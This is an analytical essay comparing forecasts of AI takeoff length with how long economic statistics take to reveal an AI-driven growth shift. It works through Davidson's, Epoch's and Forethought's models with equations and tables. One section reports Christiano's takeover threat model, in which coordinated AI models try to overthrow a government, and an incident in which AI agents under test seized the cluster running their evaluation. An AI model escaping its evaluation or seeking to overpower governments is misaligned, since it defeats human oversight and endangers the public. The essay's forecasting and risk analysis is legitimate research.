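# AI takeoff length and economic detection delay: when would the statistics give warning in time?

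## The two durations and how to compare them

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating part or all of AI research to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters try to model the length of this period because it limits how much time companies and governments would have to react. Economists study how long it takes to distinguish a change in the underlying growth rate from the usual quarterly fluctuations. Comparing the two durations gives a rough idea of whether, if AI research became automated, official economic statistics would register the effects early enough for anyone to act on them.

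Statistics are an indirect way to watch AI research, but AI companies hold the direct evidence. The most detailed outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, a leading developer. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Companies also decide whether to grant such access, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Statistical agencies publish growth figures on a fixed calendar, and AI developers cannot redact them, but the figures come late.

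### Where a takeoff starts and ends

Time zero in the comparison is full automation of AI research, when AI systems do all the work of improving AI. The closest milestone in current forecasts is the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly where a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human team in the world and no AI. People could still contribute something useful at that point, because the test only compares AI alone with humans alone, so full automation in the strict sense might come a little later. The gap may be small, since *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), an earlier forecasting model from the same group, treats the milestone as making human researchers obsolete.

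AI research had not reached time zero by October 2026. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and AI accounted for most of the acceleration, but human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Lifland and colleagues expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that somewhat below one half. The comparison measures everything relative to time zero, so it does not need a date, but anyone deciding when to start watching the statistics does. If full automation came in mid-2027 and its economic effects began six months earlier, they would begin around the start of 2027.

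The takeoff ends at superintelligence, which AI Futures Project defines as an AI that is better than the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Others use the word more loosely. Zvi writes of a superintelligence that can fully automate AI research, which would make the time from full automation to superintelligence zero by definition.

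Models of takeoff also need a quantity that grows between the milestones. Many use effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a developer trains a model with ten times the computing power, and its new algorithms need only a fifth of the computation for the same result, effective compute rises fiftyfold, or about 1.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Better algorithms can raise effective compute without any new chips, so these models depend heavily on the returns to software research, written r. AI-driven software progress speeds up as it feeds on itself if r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

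Effective compute is hard to define and interpret. In its August 2026 update, AI Futures Project points out that software efficiency can only be defined relative to a measure of capability, because someone has to decide what counts as the same result. The group also doubts that a single figure for training compute still determines what a system can do.

A takeoff length means nothing without its endpoints, and forecasters use several:

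- from AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform 100% of them;
- from the Automated Coder (AI for which a leading developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding) to superintelligence;
- from full automation of AI research to a stated amount of further progress, for example three orders of magnitude of effective compute.

These measures can give very different numbers for the same future. In an invented history, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2027, and the Automated Coder arrives in January 2029. Full automation of AI research follows in January 2030, AI that can perform every cognitive task in July 2030, and superintelligence in January 2031. Effective compute grows by three orders of magnitude between January and October 2030. Because the measures start and end at different points, the takeoff lasts three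 and a half years measured by cognitive tasks, two years measured from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, and nine months measured by effective compute.

Published takeoff figures have to be converted to a common length before they can be compared with a delay in the statistics. Takeoff length, T, is the time from full automation of AI research to decisive capability, the level of AI capability after which a warning no longer changes the outcome. Converting a published figure means subtracting any time before full automation or after decisive capability, and adding the missing time if the figure stops short of decisive capability. If superintelligence is the decisive level, all the figures in the invented history convert to a T of one year. For instance, the two-year figure measured from the Automated Coder includes one year before full automation, which is subtracted.

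### Why decisive capability may come before superintelligence

Superintelligence usually stands in for decisive capability, partly because takeoff models already include it as a milestone. The real threshold could well be lower, because superintelligence requires superiority at virtually every cognitive task and overpowering a government probably does not. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI systems to have advantages over humanity in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. A system could excel at these without being superintelligent. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and formerly headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, sees a risk that large numbers of AI models, acting together outside human control, will attempt to bring down a government as soon as 2027, and he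 does not rule out that they would succeed.

Part of Christiano's evidence is an incident earlier in 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. Christiano thinks the episode went almost the way a takeover attempt would, except mainly that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. Both differences concern the agents' aims rather than their skill, which suggests that one should not wait for a further jump in ability before worrying. But a test cluster is far easier to take over than a state, so the incident is better evidence about how an attempt might unfold than about whether it would work. Mother Jones reports that expecting an overthrow within months remains an outlier view even among people who worry about AI takeover. Many premises of the argument are hotly contested,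 and the more common view in that community is that such extreme risks are a few years away.

The threshold could also come early without a contest of strength. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, that is, to make it reliably pursue what its developers intend, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. If they are right and nobody can undo the damage, the threshold falls at or just after time zero, so T is close to zero even if superintelligence is still a year away. They also expect that China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself. After such a theft, a pause by the original developer would no longer stop the technology.

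Decisive capability could instead come after superintelligence. Zvi separates the time until a system with given capabilities exists from the times until it affects the physical world, until the point of no return, and until a visible takeover. A capability has to be used before it affects the outcome, and people may still be able to change course in the meantime, particularly if the system does what its operators want. Zvi also expects people to lose control gradually, so anyone who gives a value for T should say which point in that process they mean.

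### What the economic statistics measure

The basic economic quantity is the growth shift, g, the number of percentage points AI adds to annual growth in output or productivity. Which series one watches makes a large difference.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a period, and its growth rate here is always net of inflation. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the measured quantities of labour and capital do not account for, which economists read, loosely, as how well an economy uses what it has. A standard identity connects the growth rates:

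growth of GDP = α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of hours worked + growth of total factor productivity

Here α is the share of national income that goes to capital owners. Subtracting growth in hours worked from both sides shows that labour productivity growth equals α times the growth of capital per hour, plus total factor productivity growth.

Two invented cases show how AI could move one series and leave another unchanged. Both set α at 0.35, and all figures are percent a year.

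| Case | GDP | Labour productivity | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: capital grows 3, hours grow 1 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Data-centre boom: capital grows 5, hours grow 1 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Firms save labour: capital grows 3, hours stay flat, output grows as before | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.65 |

In the data-centre boom, GDP growth and labour productivity growth each shift by 0.7 points, while total factor productivity growth does not change. When firms use AI to produce the same output with fewer hours, labour productivity growth shifts by 1 point and total factor productivity growth by 0.65 points. GDP growth does not change in this second case, so someone watching only GDP would never see a warning.

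### The warning margin

Both durations are measured in years on a timeline that puts full automation of AI research at 0. The economic lead, L, is the time from the start of the growth shift to full automation. It is negative if the shift begins after full automation, which would happen if AI developers automated their own research before the rest of the economy had made much use of AI. The detection delay, D, is the time from the start of the growth shift to the day it can be distinguished from noise in the published data.

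The detection delay, D, has two parts. The inference delay is the number of periods of data needed to tell a growth shift from ordinary fluctuation. The publication delay, P, is the time from the end of a measured period to the release of its first official figure. For example, a detection delay of one year could consist of three quarters of data and a three-month wait for the last figure. The total can range from one quarter to more than a decade, depending on the size of the shift.

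The table lists the events in order for an example where T is 1 year, L is 0.5 years and D is 1 year. The dates follow the invented history above, with superintelligence as the decisive level.

| Event | Position on the axis | Example | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth shift begins | −L | −0.5 | July 2029 |
| Full automation of AI research | 0 | 0 | January 2030 |
| Published data reveal the shift | −L + D | 0.5 | July 2030 |
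| Decisive capability | T | 1 | January 2031 |

The warning margin, M, is the time between detection and decisive capability:

M = T − (−L + D) = T + L − D

In the example, M is 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the warning comes six months ahead. If the growth shift began half a year after full automation instead of half a year before, L and M would both be −0.5, so the shift would show up in the statistics six months too late.

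The choice of endpoint can reverse the result just as easily. If L and D stay as they are in the example but decisive capability comes four months after full automation instead of twelve, M falls to minus two months, even though the economy, the statistics and the pace of AI progress are unchanged. The opposite mistake is to use the two-year figure from the Automated Coder as T, which gives a margin of eighteen months and overstates it by a year.

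A positive margin, M, means the warning arrives, but the warning is useful only if M also exceeds the response time, R. Six months would be ample for a single company, which might stop a training run within weeks. But Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. If the agreement took two years to negotiate, a six-month warning would be of little use for that purpose. Disagreement also lengthens R. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for a voluntary slowdown, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and US President Donald Trump did not, as The Indian Express reports.

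The condition M > R also sets an upper limit on the detection delay, since it is equivalent to D < T + L − R. If T is 1 year, L is 0.5 years and the response takes three months, the shift has to be detectable in the data within fifteen months of its start. Shortening the detection delay by a month increases M by the same amount as lengthening the takeoff by a month.

T would be longer if developers slowed down, though. The AI Futures Project's forecasts since August 2026 assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a T taken from them is the time available if nobody slows down. A partial response can therefore leave more time for a fuller one. If developers responded to the warning in the example with a six-month pause that actually stopped progress, decisive capability would move from January to July 2031, and governments would have a year from detection instead of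 six months.

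## Takeoff length in compute-centric models

A compute-centric model estimates the length of a takeoff by dividing a gap in effective compute by the rate at which effective compute grows. The gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do only some of them. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built such a model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, wrote the code and ran the simulations. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, introduced an online version in which anyone can change the inputs.

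In Davidson's model, takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from handing the task to AI and could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they have done so. The model also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does those tasks. At the 20% mark, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion.

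### How far AI has to go

Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do every cognitive task would take about 10³⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) with 2020 algorithms. He assumes that training it to do 20% of tasks would take 10³², a gap of four orders of magnitude. He considers a gap of anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

The evidence on the size of the gap is weak and conflicting. The training run for OpenAI's GPT-3 was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might take AI from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100%. That would make the gap about five orders of magnitude. Brain sizes suggest a gap closer to two orders of magnitude. If the link between brain size and IQ among humans held far outside the human range, someone with a brain ten times bigger would score about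 120 points higher. Training an AI model ten times bigger takes perhaps a hundred times more computation. But the comparison with brains treats intelligence as a single scale. AI may be so much better suited to some tasks than others that it automates a fifth of them long before it can do the rest, which would widen the gap.

### How fast effective compute grows

The effective compute behind the biggest training run is the product of three quantities:

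effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Their growth rates therefore add together. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. From then on, world spending on AI computation doubles about every three years, and the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a limit.

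Software and hardware improve through research, which runs into diminishing returns as ideas become harder to find. Epoch AI writes the standard equation for software as:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here S is software efficiency, I is research input per year, and θ is a constant chosen to fit observed growth. A higher φ means progress gets harder more quickly as software improves. If λ is below 1, doubling research input less than doubles the rate of progress, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. When research input grows at a steady rate, software growth settles at r times that rate, where r = λ/φ is the returns to software research.

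Davidson estimates r at about 1.25 for software, so each doubling of cumulative research spending gives 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If cumulative spending grows by 25% a year, software efficiency grows by about 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years. For hardware, r is about 5. Hardware efficiency still doubles only about every three years at first, because even a large rise in annual research spending takes years to raise the cumulative total much.

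Together these trends raise effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and by about 0.4 once the largest training run can no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips. At those rates, an increase of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years.

### How AI speeds up its own development

The eight-year figure leaves out any help from AI. To include it, Davidson borrows a formula that economists use for automation, in which output depends on many tasks that all limit one another:

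Y = (∫ yᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ below 0

The integral runs over all tasks, yᵢ is the amount of work done on task i, and Y is total output. Because ρ is negative, a huge amount of work on one task cannot fully make up for a shortage on another.

Suppose AI automates a share x of the tasks, and the people who used to do them move to the rest. Each remaining task then gets 1/(1−x) times as much human work. If AI only keeps pace on its own tasks, total output rises by the same factor. If AI can do unlimited work on its tasks, they drop out of the integral, and the remaining human tasks set a ceiling:

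largest possible rise in output = 1/(1−x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to about 2, automating half multiplies it by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists three production functions of this form, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. If AI automates half of the research tasks, research input (I in the equation above) at least doubles. Software and hardware then improve faster, so effective compute grows faster and AI can soon automate more tasks. Growth in output strengthens this feedback loop because it leaves more money for chips.

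Some tasks need machines, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no additional machinery would raise GDP only about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. Software research needs computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could also slow progress.

### How long the model says takeoff lasts

With Davidson's best guess for every input, takeoff lasts about five years. Without AI's help, the full simulation takes about twelve years, because it includes bottlenecks that the eight-year calculation leaves out. He also ran 10,000 simulations with different combinations of inputs, which gave a median of 2.9 years. The median is lower than the best-guess result partly because he threw out combinations implying that AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks or 5% of research tasks, which reduced the median gap to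 3.3 orders of magnitude. In many of the simulations, research is also easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

The table gives the years from 20% to 100% automation, assuming that AI reaches 100% before 2100.

| Percentile | Simulations, whole economy | Simulations, AI research tasks | Davidson's own view, whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
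| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 |

Davidson's own range is wider because the simulations leave out sudden jumps in capability and ordinary delays in developing and using AI. The online description reports a slightly longer median of 3.6 years from another run.

A set of slides on the model, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, derives the range by dividing the size of the gap by the speed at which it is crossed. A gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude, crossed at 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, takes about three years. A gap of one crossed at two a year takes six months, and a gap of eight crossed at half an order of magnitude a year takes sixteen years.

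When Davidson varied the inputs one at a time, the computation needed for full automation affected takeoff length most, followed by the size of the gap. Next came how much researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, the returns to software research, and how much easier AI research is to automate than other work. If full automation takes little computation, the gap cannot be very wide. The largest training run also starts with a smaller share of the world's chips, and developers can quickly multiply that share. Lowering the median requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ operations cuts the median takeoff from 2.9 to 1.7 years.

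### Which part of the takeoff counts towards T

Nearly all of the three years comes before time zero. In the model, AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the economy as a whole, so it is fully automated shortly before AI can do every cognitive task. T is the short interval between those two points plus the time from the second point to superintelligence.

Davidson estimates the second part separately, at probably less than a year. By the time developers can train AI that does every cognitive task, they should be able to run enough copies to increase the work going into software research more than tenfold. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year with human effort alone. A tenfold speed-up would shorten the next doubling to about five weeks, and he expects a month or less because the AI systems would not sleep and might think much faster than people. Chip production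 may also be growing quickly by then.

The estimate is a judgement rather than a result of the 10,000 simulations, and it could be wrong in several ways. Further software improvements may have become much harder to find by that stage, or researchers may have to wait for expensive experiments and training runs that last months. If full automation needed fewer than about 10²⁸ operations, it might arrive before the world had enough chips to run that many copies. In the slides, a period of under twelve months is only more likely than not, so T could well be more than a year.

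T could also be close to zero. Davidson thinks AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. If that is the decisive level, only the short interval before full automation of the wider economy remains.

### What happens to output in the model

The model also produces a path for gross world product (GDP for the whole world). The slides and Davidson's report contain the same doubling times, and the formula 2^(1/doubling time) − 1 converts them to annual growth rates.

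| Years before 100% automation | Doubling time of world output (years) | Annual growth of world output | Doubling time of software efficiency (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 | 3% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 9% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 33% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 169% | 0.2 |

Each figure is a median across simulations, taken separately for each quantity, so the rows do not describe a single history.

Without AI, world output in the model grows by about 3% a year. The growth shift, g, is therefore about 6 percentage points five years before full automation and about 30 points two years before. Growth has already tripled before takeoff officially begins, because AI typically reaches the 20% mark 2.9 years before full automation. Taken at face value, these figures would give an economic lead, L, of nearly five years.

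Output moves this early because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it. As soon as AI can readily do a task, it does that task everywhere. The people it replaces immediately move to other useful work, and there is nearly always enough computing power to run the AI. Under these assumptions, even modest automation has a large effect. By the formula above, a rise in the automated share of tasks from 10% to 20% over two years would add between 6% and 19% a year to output.

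Davidson points out that the missing delays make the growth rates too high and the growth too early. If every firm took two years to put AI to use and nothing else changed, growth of 9% would arrive three years before full automation, and growth of 33% only at full automation. Slower growth would also leave less money for chips, so full automation would probably come later. But he expects delays to be short in AI research and chip production, where firms face fewer regulations and do not have to win over customers.

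Davidson does not expect the economic lead in his table to materialise. He thinks the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to output and AI being able to kill everyone will be many years shorter than the model implies, and could plausibly be negative. He has also estimated that there is about a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year, or about 3% of world output, when it first becomes able to disempower humanity. The table is better read as showing the earliest that output could respond.

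### Objections to the model

A critic who went through the code found that it calculates the requirement for every level of automation from two inputs, the requirement for 100% and the gap between 20% and 100%. This affects the early growth in output. If a user assumes that the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ operations instead of 10³⁶ but leaves the requirement for 20% at 10³², the requirement for 5% falls from about 4 × 10³⁰ to about 3 × 10²⁹, although nothing has been learned about easy tasks. Investors then wake up about two and a half years sooner. When the critic set the requirements below 20% separately, the wake-up date did not change and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

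The dispute is about how the difficulty of easy tasks relates to that of hard ones. Davidson has little direct evidence on this for any level of automation. He replied that if tasks above the 20% mark are close together in difficulty, one would expect those below it to be too. The critic accepted this as a drawback of setting the two ranges separately. Assuming similar spacing in both ranges seems a reasonable default, but the date at which output begins to grow faster depends heavily on that assumption.

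Another problem is that the model has a fixed list of tasks, while new ones keep appearing in real economies, and AI may at first be bad at some of them. Davidson acknowledges that the list will change. He suggests raising the requirement for full automation to cover the new tasks and making ρ more negative, so that unautomated work holds back output more. The critic objects that the requirement would then depend on which tasks exist when full automation arrives, so the user would have to forecast that date before running the model meant to predict it.

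The critic also doubts that the inputs can vary independently. If the model holds the difficulty of full automation fixed, a longer takeoff brings full automation forward, because useful AI arrives earlier and speeds up research. But the same obstacles could both lengthen takeoff and delay everything else. For example, training data for harder tasks might be scarce, and investors might lose interest while developers looked for more. The model does not include data as an input and cannot show such an investment slump.

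Another reader worried that the argument implies the industrial revolution should also have caused explosive growth, since it may have automated 70% or more of pre-industrial work. The growth formula is consistent with that history. Automating 70% of tasks multiplies output by between 3.3 and 37, which over 150 years is between 0.8% and 2.4% a year. Growth in the model is explosive because most of the automation happens within a few years, so the prediction is only as credible as the short takeoff.

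### GATE: investment that looks ahead

Davidson calls his treatment of investment "hacky" because spending simply speeds up when AI reaches a set level. In Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, *GATE* (2025), investment instead depends on what AI is expected to earn. The technical paper divides the model into three parts: investment produces effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, and automation raises output, some of which goes back into AI.

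World output in GATE depends on labour and capital:

Y = E^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

E is effective labour, which combines people and AI workers, K is conventional capital, and F is inputs in fixed supply, such as land. By default, α is 0.35 and μ is zero, so doubling effective labour alone raises output by 57%. Epoch AI combines tasks into effective labour with the same type of formula as Davidson's, but sets ρ at −0.65. Unlimited AI work on half of all tasks could then raise effective labour at most 5.8-fold, and output about threefold until firms built more capital. The default gap from 20% to 100% automation is about six orders of magnitude.

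An imaginary planner decides how to divide output between consumption, conventional capital, chips and research. The planner chooses the path that maximises the total value of a typical household's consumption over time:

∫ e^(−(β−n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) dt

Here c is consumption, β is the rate at which people discount the future, and n is population growth. With a higher η, an extra dollar is worth less to people who are already rich, so giving up consumption now for a much richer future is less attractive.

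The planner knows from the start that AI will eventually automate every task. Each year sooner that full automation arrives is worth an enormous amount, so it makes sense to spend heavily on chips and research years before AI earns much. The main constraint is the cost of moving quickly. Epoch AI makes this cost rise much more steeply with speed for chips than for other capital, because chip factories take around two years to build and depend on a complicated supply chain.

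Through this mechanism, investment in computing may rise to more than 10% of world output, about fifty times the level when the model came out. Under the default settings, 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, goes to AI immediately, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic.

An optional setting removes the planner's certainty, which real investors do not have. In Epoch AI's example, investors initially assign a 50% chance to AI never being able to automate more than half of all tasks, 30% to a limit of 80%, and 20% to no limit. Once AI has automated more than half of tasks, they split the first 50% equally between the other two possibilities, which become 55% and 45%. This setting slows investment, automation and growth. Another option reduces research spending to account for benefits that go to competitors.

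In GATE, annual output growth during the period of automation rises to between 2 and 20 times the usual 3%, or roughly 6% to 60%. According to Epoch AI, the gains build up over about a decade, and growth accelerates most sharply towards the end. The acceleration resembles Davidson's, but the order of events differs. Investment in GATE shifts from conventional capital to chips, factories and data centres while AI is still producing little, so the mix of spending changes before total output does.

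GATE has no technological progress outside AI, which makes growth too slow. It also lets AI software replace human labour in every task without robots or other equipment, which makes growth too fast. By default, displaced workers move to other tasks immediately, as they do in Davidson's model. Epoch AI recommends using the results as a description of how the model's parts interact, not as precise predictions.

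GATE cannot supply a value for T because its definition of full automation includes physical work, which AI might not master until well after it has taken over AI research. Epoch AI also warns that the model probably predicts poorly near and after full automation. For instance, once AI can do every task, the planner stops training new systems because the model assigns no value to abilities beyond those of humans.

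### How newer inputs change the dates

Davidson's model quickly became outdated. His simulations gave a median date of 2043 for AI able to automate every cognitive task, and the online model's central estimate was around 2040. An outside update based on data up to late 2024 changed two inputs. Effective compute in the largest training runs was growing about twelvefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original. The update also assumed that the AI of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowers the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to about 2 × 10³².

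Faster growth in compute alone moves full automation from 2040 to 2034, and the lower requirement alone moves it to 2032. Together they move it to late 2028. The estimate of compute growth rests on measured trends. The estimate of the requirement is much less certain, because it converts interviews with researchers and scores on short programming and research exercises into a share of all research work. With plausible alternatives for both inputs, the date ranges from the end of 2026 to about 2035. The early end of that range looks unlikely, because AI research was still some way from full automation in October 2026.

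In GATE's published results, which start at the beginning of 2025, AI can automate most tasks within two decades even under conservative assumptions. Epoch AI's default requirement for full automation is about 3 × 10³⁶ operations, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude above the largest training run at the start. Using 2 × 10³² instead would reduce the gap to about 6.6 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI puts the trend in computing power at half an order of magnitude a year, and at that rate the difference between the two requirements amounts to around eight years. This estimate is rough because compute does not grow at a constant rate in GATE, and the two models measure effective compute relative to the algorithms of different years.

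The updated version of Davidson's model brings full automation forward by more than a decade but changes the length of takeoff much less. The period from wake-up to full automation shrinks from about four years to two or three. The move to superintelligence takes one to two years in total, and about three quarters of the growth in effective compute comes in the year after full automation, so T remains roughly a year.

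## Takeoff length when software improves itself

Davidson's estimate that the last step to superintelligence would probably take less than a year was a judgement. He and Thomas Houlden later modelled the period after full automation of AI research in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software, and the better software then does research faster still. Forethought thinks such an explosion would probably fit more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into less than a year.

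The simulation starts when a developer begins using AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which raises research labour 900-fold. This start matches time zero because AI does all the research from then on. It comes somewhat before the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone in the AI Futures forecasts, which requires AI to match the best human researcher, so a takeoff measured from that milestone would be shorter.

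Forethought's simulation keeps the number of chips constant and includes no pauses to understand new systems or check that they are safe. Developers would probably keep adding chips, which would make progress faster than in the simulation, but any pauses would slow it down.

### How the loop works

As in Davidson's earlier model, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(−φ) × I^λ, but S now measures software in units of research labour. An improvement doubles S if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Research input, I, combines labour with computing power for experiments:

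I = N^α × C^(1−α)

N is the amount of AI labour, C is compute for experiments, and α is the weight of labour. Since AI does all the research, N is proportional to S. With C fixed, the two equations combine into one:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λα − φ)

The returns to software research, r, are now λα/φ instead of λ/φ, because labour grows with software while compute does not.

The equation leads to a simple rule for how long each doubling of software takes:

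next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

In this rule, p is λα, which Forethought estimates at 0.3. Instantly doubling labour would then raise the pace of progress by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 23%. If r is 1, the rule's exponent is zero and every doubling takes as long as the one before. Each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last if r is 1.2, and about 15% more if r is 0.6.

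Forethought assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from compute. With compute fixed, all progress must come from software, so three years of total progress requires six years of software progress at the recent pace. If r is 1 and software has no upper limit, AI that makes software research f times as fast completes those six years of progress in 72/f months, which is 36 months at a speed-up of 2, nine months at 8, and about two months at 32.

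Other values of r need the doubling rule. Forethought estimates that software has recently doubled every three months, so six years of software progress amounts to 24 doublings. With p at 0.3 and still no upper limit, they take this many months:

| r | Speed-up of 2 | Speed-up of 8 | Speed-up of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 271 | 68 | 17 |
| 1 | 36 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 1.2 | 25 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| 2.4 | 12 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

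A low r lengthens the takeoff far more than a high r shortens it. At a speed-up of 8, lowering r from 1 to 0.6 lengthens the takeoff by almost five years, while raising r to 2.4 shortens it by six months.

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that even infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. At an r of 1.2 and a speed-up of 8, software would become infinitely good after eleven months. Forethought prevents this by adding a ceiling on software efficiency. Each doubling lowers r by the same amount, and r reaches zero at the ceiling:

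r after n doublings = r₀ × (1 − n/K)

Here r₀ is the starting value of r, and K is the number of doublings between time zero and the ceiling. Progress accelerates until r falls to 1, which happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of those doublings. That fraction is one sixth for a starting value of 1.2 and a little over half for 2.4.

Suppose the ceiling is eleven years of total progress away, or 88 doublings. With a speed-up of 8 and an r that starts at 1.2, software progress accelerates from 8 to about 11 times its recent pace, then slows after the fifteenth doubling. The first three years' worth of total progress takes a little over seven months, about one month longer than without a ceiling. The ceiling affects how far progress eventually goes much more than how long this first stretch takes.

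### Where the parameter values come from

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling (orders of magnitude) | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of more parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The range for the initial speed-up rests largely on guesses by AI researchers. In a survey, five of them estimated that AI progress as a whole would become between 2 and 20 times faster, which Forethought converts into about a tenfold speed-up of software alone. Their answers about separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied a 28-fold speed-up. Forethought's own formula gives a 15-fold speed-up by multiplying 2.8, for having 30 times as many researchers, by 5.5, for having them think 30 times as fast.

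Forethought chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements before time zero. When the paper appeared on LessWrong as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a commenter worried that its formal presentation would make such guesses look like evidence. The worry is fair for this parameter in particular, because takeoff length is inversely proportional to it.

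The evidence on r is better because r has a historical counterpart, the number of times software doubled when total research effort doubled. The best data come from computer vision, where Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. Daniel Eth and Davidson drew on these estimates earlier in 2025 to argue that software progress could accelerate after full automation. Forethought starts from the same figure and adjusts it step by step.

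| Reason for the adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Further improvements become harder to find before 2030 | 1.2 |

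The starting point is a measurement, but most of the adjustments are judgements, and some are large enough to change the answer. Forethought multiplies by 2 in the first adjustment, because small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Without that adjustment, the final estimate would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down from the start. Without only the last adjustment, the estimate would be 1.7.

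As a check, Forethought also estimates r from only the improvements that let AI run on less compute, and gets a value between 1 and 2. This estimate leaves out the three downward adjustments at the bottom of the table. Applying them in the same proportion would lower the range to 0.3 to 0.6.

Data for other kinds of software do not settle the question either. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that researchers rarely have detailed data on software progress over time. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find a substantial probability that r exceeds 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But the data are weak and the standard model may be wrong, so they prefer targeted experiments to refining the estimates.

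The distance to the ceiling is the most speculative of the main inputs. Forethought assumes that training the first AI that can automate AI research takes about 10²⁸ operations, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. Matching human learning would therefore improve efficiency by about four orders of magnitude, with an uncertainty range of two to six.

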